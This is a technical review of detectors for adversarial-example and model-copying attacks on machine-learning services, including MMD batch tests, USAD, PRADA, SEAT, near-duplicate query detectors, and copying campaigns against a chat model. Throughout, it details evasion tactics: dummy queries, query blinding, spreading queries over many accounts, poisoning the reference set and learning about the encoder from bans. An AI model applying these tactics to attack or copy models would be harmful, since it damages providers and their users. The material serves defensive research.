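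Zhou and colleagues tested five attacks: fast gradient sign, basic iterative, Carlini–Wagner, projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks. With batches of 50 and a limit of 4/255, USAD's power was at least 97% for all five, on both a CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet ResNet. With a limit of 1/255, it ranged from 22% to 81% on CIFAR-10 and from 14% to 75% on ImageNet. It was 53% for a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, which is the most relevant comparison with the 2017 failure because the changes are about the same size. With an image transformer, a different type of network, USAD flagged every ImageNet batch even at 1/255.

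USAD also flagged every batch of 50 images that Zhou and colleagues had generated using other networks, while SAMMD flagged 19% to 79% of them. USAD could therefore help against transfer attacks, but only when many such images arrive together.

### Mixed batches

An attacker can also hide adversarial images among innocent ones. Zhou and colleagues kept the batch at 50 and varied the mixture, again with projected gradient descent at 4/255:

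| Adversarial images among 50 | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | Spread alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 62% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 34% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 27% | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| 0 (false positives) | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

With ten adversarial images in the batch, SAMMD and MMD-DUAL did barely better than chance. USAD did worse than its spread statistic alone, because its instability component flagged only 7% of these batches and weakened the combined signal. The spread statistic is better against an attacker who only mixes adversarial images with normal ones, but tests of adaptive attacks show that an attacker who knows about it can suppress it fairly easily.

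As expected, larger batches make it easier to detect an attack diluted by normal traffic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied MMD to text queries to catch people copying a language model, using an encoder that places queries with similar meanings close together. The detector compares windows of 1,500 queries with past innocent traffic. It flagged 59% of windows when 5% of the queries came from an attack, 94% when 10% did, and all of them from 25% upwards. Detection depended heavily on window size. In a test on five of their fourteen pairs of attack and normal data, the detector caught a 10% share 94% of the time in windows of 1,500 queries, but only 5% of the time in windows of 100.

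The false positive rate was 0.3%. Liu, Guo and Dong set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from comparisons between innocent batches. The rate was lower than the 5% this might suggest because the score for each incoming window is averaged over 20 reference batches, which removes some of the noise in single comparisons. A rate this low is unlikely to hold on a real service, because the innocent windows were drawn at random from the same pool of queries as the reference set and so contained no sudden shifts in what users wanted. In many of the tests, the attack queries also came from a different kind of text, such as Wikipedia passages sent to a model for film reviews.

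### Attacks that imitate normal data

An attacker who knows about the test can try to keep its statistic low for the whole batch while still fooling the model.

Gao and colleagues tried two such attacks on SAMMD, which detected both. The first only minimised the test statistic, and 89% of its images fooled the classifier. The second also maximised the classifier's error, and 61% of its images succeeded, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. Gao and colleagues add that a real attacker could not target the exact kernel, because the defender trains it on the suspicious data after receiving them.

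The attack on USAD maximised the classifier's error minus the test statistic. With ten images, it cut the power of the spread statistic from 100% to 19%, the instability statistic from 49% to 39%, and USAD from 100% to 82%. USAD's power returned to almost 100% with 20 images, but the spread statistic's power reached only 61% with 50 images. An attacker can apparently restore a normal spread of features fairly easily, but has more difficulty making the images stable under noise.

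Neither experiment establishes how well these tests resist a determined attacker. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious way of combining the two aims often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. In their own first attack on a detector based on the network's uncertainty, 60% of images were still detected, because the terms for the two aims differed so much in scale that no weighting worked. They had to reformulate the attack to defeat the detector. The attack on USAD subtracts one term from the other, with no weight to adjust, and the iterative attacks in that paper ran for only five steps. In the SAMMD experiment, the attack that tried to fool the classifier fooled it less often than the attack that ignored it, which suggests a poor search more than a strong defence.

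Attacks can also imitate the way clean images respond to noise. A detector from 2019 adds noise to an image and measures how the logits, the raw scores that the network gives each class, change. For adversarial images, they tend to move back towards the true class. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes an attack that makes the logits of both the clean and the noisy image follow the distribution for innocent images. It bypassed both the original detector and one repeatedly retrained on such attacks. This suggests that adversarial images need not have an unstable response to noise, but the result does not apply directly to USAD, which compares batches using features, while the 2019 detector judges single images using logits.

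Liu, Guo and Dong measured how much accuracy a copied model loses when the attacker imitates normal queries. They modified an attack on a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, so that it selected queries that looked more like normal ones. When the attack made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70%. At 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Since guessing would score about 50%, the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search a larger pool of queries or paraphrase them, and might then lose less accuracy.

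### When the reference set is wrong

An attacker can also influence the data that the provider treats as normal. If a slow attack gets into the reference set unnoticed, the test learns to expect it. Liu, Guo and Dong mixed attack queries into the reference set and recalibrated the detector:

| Attack queries in the reference set | Innocent windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
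|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 60% | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% |
| 5% | 63% | 0.3% | 57% |
| 10% | 94% | 63% | 0% |

If the reference set contains attack queries, a window with the same share of them will match it, while a clean window will differ from it. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference set, the detector flagged most clean windows and almost none of the windows with 5% attack queries.

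Even a clean reference set goes out of date as users change. Zhou and colleagues report that in one experiment with a harmless shift, the two USAD statistics clearly separated the shifted batches from adversarial ones. That would help an analyst investigate an alarm but would not prevent the alarm.

### From a suspicious batch to a suspicious input

An alarm applies to the whole batch. Grosse and colleagues state that their test can reveal that an attack is under way but cannot identify the manipulated inputs. If ten images in a batch of 50 are adversarial and the provider refuses the batch, it also refuses 40 normal images. If the batch mixes several customers' traffic, the alarm does not show which account to investigate. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose USAD as a monitor that triggers further steps, such as slowing down the source, running checks that need more computation or asking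 a person to look.

One such check is a detector for single inputs, but attackers can evade it, a weakness that batch testing was supposed to avoid. Grosse and colleagues trained their classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, which caught more than 80% of them on two of the three datasets. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained digit classifier and succeeded every time, with an average distortion only 10% higher than before retraining.

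Zhou and colleagues also show how to split the USAD statistics into a contribution from each image. An analyst can start with the images that contributed most to the alarm, but the 5% limit on false positives applies only to the batch, so a high rank does not prove that an individual image is adversarial. Unless the provider holds back the model's answers until the batch is full, the test can only detect an attack after the model has answered some or all of the images.

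## Detecting model copying from the spacing of a client's queries

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA to detect model extraction without needing examples of attacks. It keeps a separate record for each client, so an alarm identifies which client triggered it. PRADA measures how far each new query lies from that client's earlier ones and raises an alarm when these distances no longer fit a normal distribution (a bell curve).

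The distance between two random points in a box is almost normally distributed, and images lie in such a box because every pixel has a lowest and a highest value. Juuti and colleagues therefore expected the distances between an ordinary client's queries to be roughly normal too. The geometry supports this only loosely, because photographs are not random points and PRADA records the distance to the *nearest* stored query, which tends to shrink as the history grows. A provider has to check on its own traffic whether ordinary clients' distances look normal.

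### The algorithm

For each query from a client, PRADA takes these steps:

1. The model labels the query. PRADA retrieves the images it has stored for this client under the same label. If there are none, it stores the query and waits for the next one.
2. It computes the distance from the query to each of those images and adds the smallest to a list.
3. If that distance is large enough, it also stores the query. The cut-off is the mean minus one standard deviation of the nearest distances for images already stored under that label. Near-copies therefore take up no memory, but their distances still count.
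4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest look normal.

For images, the distance is Euclidean: the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Juuti and colleagues tried three tests of normality and chose the Shapiro–Wilk test because it separated innocent and attack queries most clearly. Its statistic is

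W = (Σ *a*ᵢ *x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

where *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the mean, and the constants *a*ᵢ reflect where the sorted values of a normal sample would fall on average. W is close to 1 for normal data and lower for anything else.

PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold. Unlike the permutation test, PRADA does not fix the false positive rate in advance. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the provider run PRADA on benign queries for a while and choose the highest threshold that causes no alarms.

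### Why synthetic queries disturb the distances

One of the tested extraction attacks, designed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, makes new queries by altering old ones. It uses the substitute model to decide whether each pixel should become lighter or darker, then changes every pixel by the same amount. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If each changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new image lies 0.1 · √784 = 2.8 from the original, whatever digit it shows. The distances from such queries cluster at a few values.

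Ten distances are enough to see the effect, although PRADA itself waits for more than 100. Suppose an innocent client's distances are 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 13. For ten values, the test multiplies the gap between the largest and smallest by 0.574, the gap between the second largest and second smallest by 0.329, and the remaining gaps by 0.214, 0.122 and 0.040. The sum is

0.574 · 6 + 0.329 · 4 + 0.214 · 2 + 0.122 · 2 + 0.040 · 0 = 5.43

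The squared differences from the mean add up to 30, so W = 5.43² / 30 = 0.98.

An attacker sends three natural images, with distances of 9, 10 and 12, and then seven synthetic ones, each at a distance of 4 from an earlier query. The weighted gaps now add up to 7.64 and the squared differences to 88.9, so W = 0.66. With a threshold of 0.95, the detector passes the first client and flags the attacker.

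### How quickly PRADA detected attacks

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier for the MNIST digits and one for German traffic signs. They ran four attacks. The line-search attack starts with random images and searches for points near the boundaries between classes. The fixed-step attack is the one by Papernot and colleagues. The other two attacks were new. The random-target attack moves each image towards a randomly chosen class in several small steps, and the colour attack shifts an image's colours at random.

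The table shows how many queries each attacker had sent when the alarm went off.

| Model and threshold for W | False positive rate | Line search | Fixed step | Random target | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not tested |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
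| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker changed strategy, which happens after 5,000 random images in the line-search attack and after 100 natural digits or 430 natural signs in the others. On digits, PRADA raised the alarm almost as early as it could. The first image in each of the ten classes has no earlier image to compare with, so the list cannot exceed 100 distances before query 111.

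Even so, the attacker keeps the substitute trained on the natural images. With the training method Juuti and colleagues used for their own attacks, a substitute trained on just the 100 natural digits had 82.9% agreement with the target model. The random-target attack raised this to 97.9% with 102,400 queries. An early alarm did more to protect the traffic-sign model, where agreement was 32.0% after the natural images and 62.5% after the full colour attack. It also limited the substitute's use for crafting adversarial examples. On digits, the share of these examples that made the target model give the attacker's chosen label rose from 6.5% before any synthetic queries to 39.3% after the full attack.

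Once the alarm goes off, the provider can block the client. Juuti and colleagues also suggest returning the second or third most likely class, which would spoil the copy without alerting the client.

### Innocent clients with unusual distances

The false positive rates come from 30 simulated clients, each sending 6,000 images that were either drawn from one of several datasets or made of random pixels, and from a simulation of a car photographing signs as it approaches them. Each rate is the share of 50-query runs that were wrongly flagged, and a client that sends 6,000 queries produces 120 such runs. At a rate of 0.6%, an average of 0.7 runs per client would be flagged. The number of clients affected depends on whether the alarms are concentrated among a few of them.

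The car is the difficult case because its photos of one sign lie close together, while photos of different signs lie far apart, so the distances are not normally distributed even though the client is innocent. At a threshold of 0.94, the highest in the table for signs, PRADA raised many false alarms on these sequences, so the table leaves them out of that row. At 0.90, it missed the random-target attack. No threshold tested on the traffic-sign model caught that attack without raising many false alarms on the car's queries, and Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

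### Attacks that keep the distances normal

PRADA missed the random-target attack because the attack's large steps put the synthetic signs about as far apart as natural ones. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by choosing a suitable step size. Juuti and colleagues point out that a step chosen for this purpose may produce a worse copy. In their traffic-sign experiments, larger steps reduced agreement with the target but improved the transfer of adversarial examples, so an attacker who wants the copy only for crafting such examples may be no worse off.

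Dummy queries are another way to restore the expected shape. They teach the substitute nothing but fill the gaps in the list of distances until W rises above the threshold. Their cost varied widely between attacks:

| Attack | Useful queries | Dummy queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, random target | 1,600 | 4,764 |
| Digits, fixed step | 1,600 | 14,274 |
| Digits, line search | 10,000 | 79,980 |
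| Signs, random target | 6,680 | 19,986 |
| Signs, colour | 6,680 | 39,972 |
| Signs, fixed step | 6,680 | 41,160 |
| Signs, line search | 10,000 | 99,990 |

These are lower bounds because Juuti and colleagues added suitable distances to the list directly, without making images that would produce them. When they tried to make such images from noise or altered photos, the simpler methods failed to evade PRADA, and the most careful one became too slow after about 50 images.

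But an attacker can also send natural images. KnockoffNets, an extraction attack from 2019, queries the target with ordinary photos from an unrelated dataset. *D-ADD* (2025) plots PRADA's distances for this attack, using clothing images against a digit classifier and photos of other objects against a CIFAR-10 classifier. In these plots, the attack's distances look much like those from innocent queries. Natural images can also produce better copies. In the experiments of *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021), with 100,000 queries to an undefended clothing classifier, copies trained on natural images scored 79% to 83%, while those trained on synthetic images scored 59% to 72%. An attacker with enough suitable photos therefore has little reason to send the queries that PRADA detects.

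The attacker can also split the queries among accounts, since PRADA tests each client separately. For a ten-class model, it never tests an account with fewer than 111 queries. To keep every account below that limit, an attacker would need 15 accounts for 1,600 queries and about 930 for 102,400. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts defeat the detector.

### SEAT and the cost in accounts

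SEAT, a 2021 detector by Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner, counts the pairs of similar queries in each account and cancels accounts that have too many. It measures similarity with an encoder instead of pixel distance. The researchers trained the encoder on adversarially altered images so that an altered copy stays close to its original. They assume that a banned attacker will open another account, so they measure SEAT's success by how many accounts the whole extraction takes.

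Counting pairs penalises attackers who make many variants of one image. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 50 pairs. Ten variants that all resemble one another form 45 pairs, which is within the limit, but an eleventh raises the total to 55 and exceeds it. An attacker who needs 110 variants would have to divide them among 11 accounts.

According to Liu, Guo and Dong, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts across 13 sets of images, and attackers who knew about it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. That increase might deter a student with one credit card, but not an organisation that buys accounts in bulk.

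*FDINet* (2023) addresses attacks split across several clients by comparing the clients with one another. It measures how far the features of each client's queries deviate from those of the model's training data. Queries from the same extraction strategy deviate in similar ways, so two clients with matching deviations may be working together. The paper reports that 50 queries are enough to raise an alarm.

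### PRADA and SEAT on text

Copying is harder to detect this way in language models, because attackers usually send natural or natural-looking sentences with no fixed step between them. Liu, Guo and Dong tested both detectors on the fourteen pairs of attack and normal queries from their batch test, measuring distances with the same text encoder. Each simulated user sent either only normal queries or only attack queries.

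With its original rule, PRADA flagged 51.6% of innocent users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'. SEAT flagged 14.3% of innocent users and 15.0% of attackers. Neither did better than flagging at random. PRADA's assumption therefore fails for text. Innocent users' distances are often not normally distributed, and attackers' distances are no further from normal.

Liu, Guo and Dong then kept each detector's statistic but replaced its decision rule. They measured the statistic on innocent traffic and flagged any window of 1,500 queries whose value was unusually high or low. The table compares the results with those of their own MMD test.

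| Detector | Innocent windows flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged | Pure attack windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 25.4% | 77.8% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 64.5% | 100% |
| MMD | 0.3% | 93.7% | 100% |

Changing the rule helped a great deal, so the spacing of text queries does carry some information, but how to interpret it depends on what innocent users send. In two of the pairs, the attacker used Wikipedia text to copy a film-review classifier. The adapted PRADA flagged every pure attack window when innocent users sent text from one collection of reviews, and none when they sent text from another. The part of PRADA that remains useful is the broader idea of comparing a group of queries with ordinary traffic, without assuming that ordinary traffic follows a bell curve.

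### Copying campaigns in real chat traffic

Khilar ran a harder test, using about a million real messages to ChatGPT. Each simulated campaign sent about 1,640 queries a week through 50 accounts. Each account averaged 33 queries a week, about as many as a typical user sends, so PRADA would need more than three weeks of data before it could start. Khilar did not test PRADA, but monitors that judged accounts one at a time detected campaigns in at most 1% of weeks.

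The MMD test detected a campaign of generated mathematics problems in 60% of weeks. Khilar set the test's threshold to give false alarms in 1% of weeks without an attack, but the actual rate was 11.6%, because real weeks differ in what users ask and in the number of users.

Khilar's most robust detector, hollowed selection, looks for accounts whose topics deviate from normal in the same direction. It summarises each account's queries as a list of numbers and subtracts what the previous four weeks' traffic would predict. It then compares only the directions of the deviations, not their sizes, which helps against dilution. If an account's queries deviate by four units towards mathematics, replacing half of them with ordinary prompts reduces the deviation to about two, but it still points towards mathematics. Finally, the detector finds the group of accounts whose directions are most similar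 and compares its score with those of the top groups in past weeks without attacks.

Khilar settled on the design before testing it once on 17 later weeks. Hollowed selection detected the mathematics campaign every time. When half of each account's queries were ordinary prompts, it detected the campaign in 50% to 96% of cases, depending on the set-up. The false positive rate was at most 1.9%.

As with PRADA, much of the copying may be done before the first alarm. The undiluted campaign typically triggered its first alarm after one week. The 1,640 answers collected by then were enough to raise a small model's score on a school mathematics test by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 15.9 points for 10,000 answers.

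Campaigns that evaded every detector improved the small model less. The best gained 4.4 points with 3,000 queries, 42% of the 10.4 points gained by an undisguised campaign of the same size. Evasion seems to reduce the gain only when the small model lacks the skill being copied. Another model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from just 100 mathematics prompts, mostly by learning the answer format, and natural-looking prompts worked equally well. A company that already has a capable model might therefore lose little by evading detection.

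The results also favour the defender because the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined a low false positive rate with useful power.

Some innocent customers send queries that look exactly like a copying campaign. When Khilar simulated a customer testing a model on standard mathematics questions from ten accounts, hollowed selection flagged it every time. If the queries really are indistinguishable, no better statistic can tell the two apart. Suppose an innocent group that behaves just like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, independently of other traffic. A test with a false positive rate of at most α across all innocent weeks can flag at most a share α/π of the innocent weeks containing that group, because flagging more would push the rate above α. Since a week with the campaign looks the same,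 the test's power is also at most α/π. With a 1% false positive rate and such a customer in 10% of weeks, no test of the queries can detect the campaign more than 10% of the time.

A campaign that passes on real users' requests may be equally hard to distinguish by content. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) therefore links accounts using only the times their requests start and finish.

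## Searching one account's history for near-duplicate queries

An attacker who crafts an adversarial example is easier to spot from their queries than one who copies a model, because most of the queries are nearly the same image. Chen and colleagues published a detector in 2019 that searches for this repetition. Like PRADA, it keeps a separate history for each account, but it flags queries for being too close together, regardless of how the distances are distributed.

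Chen and colleagues assume that the service returns only a label and cancels an account after an alarm. As with SEAT, they measure success by the number of accounts an attacker needs, in this case to produce one adversarial example.

### Why the queries are nearly identical

To make the model label a photo of a dog as "cat", the attacker needs to know which small changes bring the image closer to the boundary between the two classes. An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate this, but one who receives only labels has to estimate it. One label gives very little information, since most small changes to the image don't change it. Close to the boundary, though, a cluster of slightly different images gets a mixture of labels, and the proportions show which way the boundary lies. The images have to be close together because a distant image gives information about a different part of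 the boundary.

The NES attack, named after an optimisation method called natural evolution strategies, starts with a real photo of a cat and gradually makes it look like the dog, keeping the label "cat" throughout. With the default settings, each step takes 200 queries, in four clusters of 50. Within a cluster, no pixel differs from its value in the central image by more than a thousandth of the pixel range.

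The Boundary attack also starts with the cat photo, but it alternates small random steps along the boundary with small steps towards the dog photo instead of estimating a direction. Because the steps are small, most of its queries barely differ from earlier ones.

### How the detector works

For each new query, the system does the following:

1. A similarity encoder converts the image into a list of 256 numbers, its encoding.
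2. The system finds the 50 nearest encodings in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the system flags the query, and the provider bans the account and clears its history. Otherwise, the new encoding joins the history.

In symbols, with E for the encoder and *x*₁ to *x*₅₀ for the nearest stored queries, the statistic is

score(*x*) = (1/50) · Σ ‖E(*x*) − E(*x*ᵢ)‖

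Chen and colleagues use an encoder because a slight rotation or shift can greatly change pixel distances. Encodings also take less space than images, and the provider doesn't have to keep its customers' pictures.

They trained the encoder on pairs of images. Some pairs consisted of an image and an altered copy, for example one that was slightly rotated or brighter. Others consisted of two different images. Training minimises a contrastive loss, which penalises copies for being far apart and different images for being close:

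L = ‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²)

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the encodings of an image and its copy, *e*₃ and *e*₄ are those of two different images, and the margin *m* is √10, or about 3.2. If the encodings of the image and its copy are 1 apart, the first term is 1. If those of the different images are 2 apart, the second term is 10 − 4 = 6, but if they are 4 apart, it is zero. Training therefore moves the encodings of copies closer together and moves those of different images apart until they are at least 3.2 from each other.

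The threshold is the value that would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone sent all 50,000 in random order. Feng and colleagues, who later attacked the detector, give it as 1.44.

A single close neighbour would be weak evidence of an attack, since an innocent customer may send the same picture twice. Averaging the distance over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces the attacker to spread the queries further apart. Chen and colleagues found that this gain levelled off at about 50 neighbours. However, a detector that uses 50 neighbours can't judge an account's first 50 queries.

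### How many accounts the attacks cost

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier. In most of the tests, the attacker had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. The table includes attacks that disguise their queries. The last column gives the number of queries per detection.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
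|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, large brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| NES, learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary, brightness changes | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 51 |
| Boundary, learned disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Substitute model trained on distant queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

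Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that a detector that compares each query with *k* stored ones and clears its history after every alarm can raise at most one alarm per *k* + 1 queries. Both undisguised attacks triggered alarms at this maximum rate, which is why accounts in both lasted 51 queries. The Boundary attack triggered fewer detections than NES only because it needed fewer queries.

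### Disguising the queries

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to learn the model's answer for an image *x* without sending *x*, a method Chen and colleagues call query blinding. The attacker uses a blinding function to disguise *x*, sends the disguised version, and uses a revealing function to estimate the answer for *x* from the answer for the disguised version. In the simplest case, the disguise is a small rotation or change in brightness, and the attacker assumes that the label stays the same.

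The NES attack almost never succeeded when attackers disguised its queries with random noise. Brightness changes worked better, but they still cut its success rate to about half. They also ruined the Boundary attack, which relies on earlier answers to adjust its step size.

The detector still raised an alarm every 51 queries when NES disguised its queries with brightness changes. Detections fell from 6,377 to 264 because the disguised version took far fewer samples per step and so sent about one twenty-fourth as many queries.

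The most effective disguise was a neural network trained to produce versions of an image that are far apart in pixel distance but keep the same label. NES triggered an average of 97 detections when it used this disguise. The disguise hid some of the attack, since an account lasted 138 queries instead of 51. The substitute-model attack in the last row triggered only 82 detections, but it rarely succeeded and aimed for the most likely wrong label, which is an easier goal.

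These tests show that the encoder is worth having. Chen and colleagues repeated some of them with a detector that uses pixel distances. Large brightness changes triggered only 60 detections, compared with 481 with the encoder, and the learned disguise triggered 12, compared with 97. The choice of detector made no difference for small brightness changes, because the disguised images were still well within the threshold for pixel distance.

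It is less clear how well the encoder would resist a stronger attacker. Chen and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of alteration that the simple disguises use, which favours the defender. The learned disguise, which was new to the encoder, did much better than the simple ones, even though it was trained to increase pixel distances and not distances between encodings. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could train a disguise against imitations of the encoder, so 97 is probably not the lowest achievable number.

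### Bans as a source of information

To build such an imitation, the attacker would need information about the encoder, which the provider keeps secret. The attacker can't submit an image and receive its encoding, but a ban reveals that the latest query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who chooses queries as efficiently as possible would learn about 5.6 bits from each account, using about 68 queries. (A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) They expect that learning enough to imitate the encoder would take thousands of accounts.

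The provider can reduce this leak by delaying bans, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. If it bans accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, such as 64 or 128, an account with up to about a million queries can be banned at only 21 points, so each ban reveals at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. However, an account may then last up to twice as long, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts.

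A finer schedule gives the attacker fewer extra queries. If the possible ban moments are 10% apart, starting from query 50, each ban reveals at most 6.7 bits, again for accounts with up to about a million queries. The attacker gains at most 10% more queries per account, which would reduce the number of accounts needed from 97 to about 88.

### The price of staying under the threshold

Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker who has only one account and somehow knows in advance which query would trigger an alarm. This attacker can stop just before that query, wait until the account's history no longer contains the earlier queries, and then continue.

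If the provider deletes queries after 100 hours, an attacker needs 97 × 100 = 9,700 hours, or more than a year, to avoid 97 detections. Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 image queries a minute would let one customer send 10.8 million in 100 hours. Storing their encodings would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider about $0.14 a month.

If the provider instead keeps each account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker doesn't have to wait, but must send 10,000 unrelated queries to push the old ones out. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand, they cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for the attack on an undefended model.

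Both estimates assume that the attacker can't open another account. Each refill of the history costs $15, so an attacker who can get a new account for less would do so instead of refilling. At $1 per account, the attack would cost about $117 ($97 for accounts and $20 for queries). The defence raises the price to $1,500 only if an account costs about $15 or more.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about ten of every 10,000 filler queries would trigger an alarm by chance. The hypothetical attacker has advance warning and can avoid these alarms, but an innocent customer can't.

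### How many innocent accounts would be banned

If false alarms were independent, the probability that an innocent account would trigger at least one in *n* queries would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

At the false positive rate used in the tests, 0.1% per query, an account that sends 1,000 innocent queries has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A service with 10,000 such accounts would receive 10 million queries, raise about 10,000 false alarms and flag about 6,300 customers. To flag only 1% of customers, the service would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% per query, a hundredth of the rate used in the tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. But the CIFAR-10 training set is too small to set a threshold for that rate reliably, since 0.001% of its 50,000 images is half an image.

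The provider could also wait for several alarms before banning an account. If alarms were independent, only about 0.4% of innocent accounts would trigger five or more in 1,000 queries. But waiting for five alarms would give the attacker about five times as many queries from each account, so the best disguised attack would need about 20 accounts instead of 97.

But false alarms are unlikely to be independent. An alarm requires 50 similar queries in the same account, and some customers send much more repetitive pictures than others. A shop that photographs every product against the same white background, for example, might trigger alarms constantly. The same 10,000 alarms would then fall on far fewer accounts, possibly only about 530, since an account with 1,000 queries can trigger at most 19. Banning 530 customers would be better than banning 6,300, but waiting for five alarms before banning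 an account would not spare them, and they would soon have the same problem with a new account.

The alarm rate also depends on the length of the history. Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on a stream of 50,000 varied images. In a history of only 1,000 equally varied images, the 50 nearest would usually be further away, so the alarm rate should be below 0.1%, and the 63% figure is probably too high. In a history of 10 million queries, the nearest neighbours would be much closer and would probably trigger more alarms. A single threshold for everyone would therefore produce the most false alarms for the largest customers.

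Tests with real camera footage suggest that repetitive traffic is a serious source of false alarms. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight, a later detector that searches all accounts' queries together, on sequences of 50 successive camera stills. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 of 100 in the ImageNet test. When they tuned it to flag none of them, it detected only 53% and 41% of attack sequences, respectively. Chen and colleagues' detector measures similarity differently and can't flag anything before query 51, but a camera that uploads one frame a second would reach that point in under a minute.

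Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why such traffic is hard to accommodate. Stateful detectors assume that innocent images are well spread out. For a detector that flags any query too close to a stored one, they prove a limit that amounts to

detection rate ≤ P(‖noise‖ ≤ *c* · *M* / (1 − α))

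where the noise is what the attacker adds to an image, *M* is the average distance between two innocent images, α is the false positive rate and *c* measures how unevenly the encoder stretches distances. The closer together the innocent images are, the lower this ceiling. However, the formula gives little help in choosing a threshold, because lowering α from 0.1% to 0.001% hardly changes it. The actual loss of detection has to be measured on the service's own traffic.

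### Attacks the detector cannot stop

Query monitoring can't reveal a transfer attack, so Chen and colleagues recommend combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made with several other models. In their tests, this training cut the success rate of untargeted transfer attacks, which accept any wrong label, from 59–74% to about 15%. But it also raised the model's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

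The detector also helps only against attackers who want a particular image misclassified. An attacker who will accept any misclassified image can send ordinary ones until the model makes a mistake. The CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong 8% of the time, so this should take about 13 images, which need not resemble each other.

Services that return confidence scores are harder to protect. Over short distances, a neural network is often nearly linear, so an attacker can estimate its scores for an image from queries some distance away. Chen and colleagues found that a version of NES using this idea succeeded against their detector.

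### Learning to misuse a model for another task

Zheng and colleagues applied the same detector to adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker uses someone else's model for a different task. In their experiments, the attacker tried to use an ImageNet classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions and retinas. The attacker placed each photograph inside a frame of specially chosen pixels and assigned several ImageNet labels to each diagnosis. The labels for one type of skin lesion, for example, included "goldfish" and "hammerhead".

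Attackers need a single frame that works for every medical image, and learning it takes many queries with slightly different frames. Depending on the task, they sent 43,680 to 134,400 queries and triggered 779 to 2,266 detections, or 83% to 97% of the maximum possible.

Preparing the frame on another model before adjusting it with queries to the target reduced detections to between 73 and 461, with little or no loss of accuracy for the attacker. On skin lesions, one attack without this preparation reached 79.4% accuracy with 805 detections, while a prepared attack on the same model reached 78.7% with 78 detections.

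Zheng and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who tries to evade it. They set the threshold using ImageNet's varied photographs, whereas retinal images look fairly similar to one another. Some of the detections may therefore reflect this similarity more than the attack, and a hospital that sent retinal scans for an honest purpose might also trigger alarms.

### If accounts are cheap

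The main objection to the detector is that it relies on bans to slow an attacker down. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested it against attackers who continue from a new account after each ban. The detector raised its first alarm after an average of 52 to 54 queries, almost as early as possible, but 78% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded. It flagged less than 2% of the attack queries because it starts again after each alarm and so can flag at most one query in 51.

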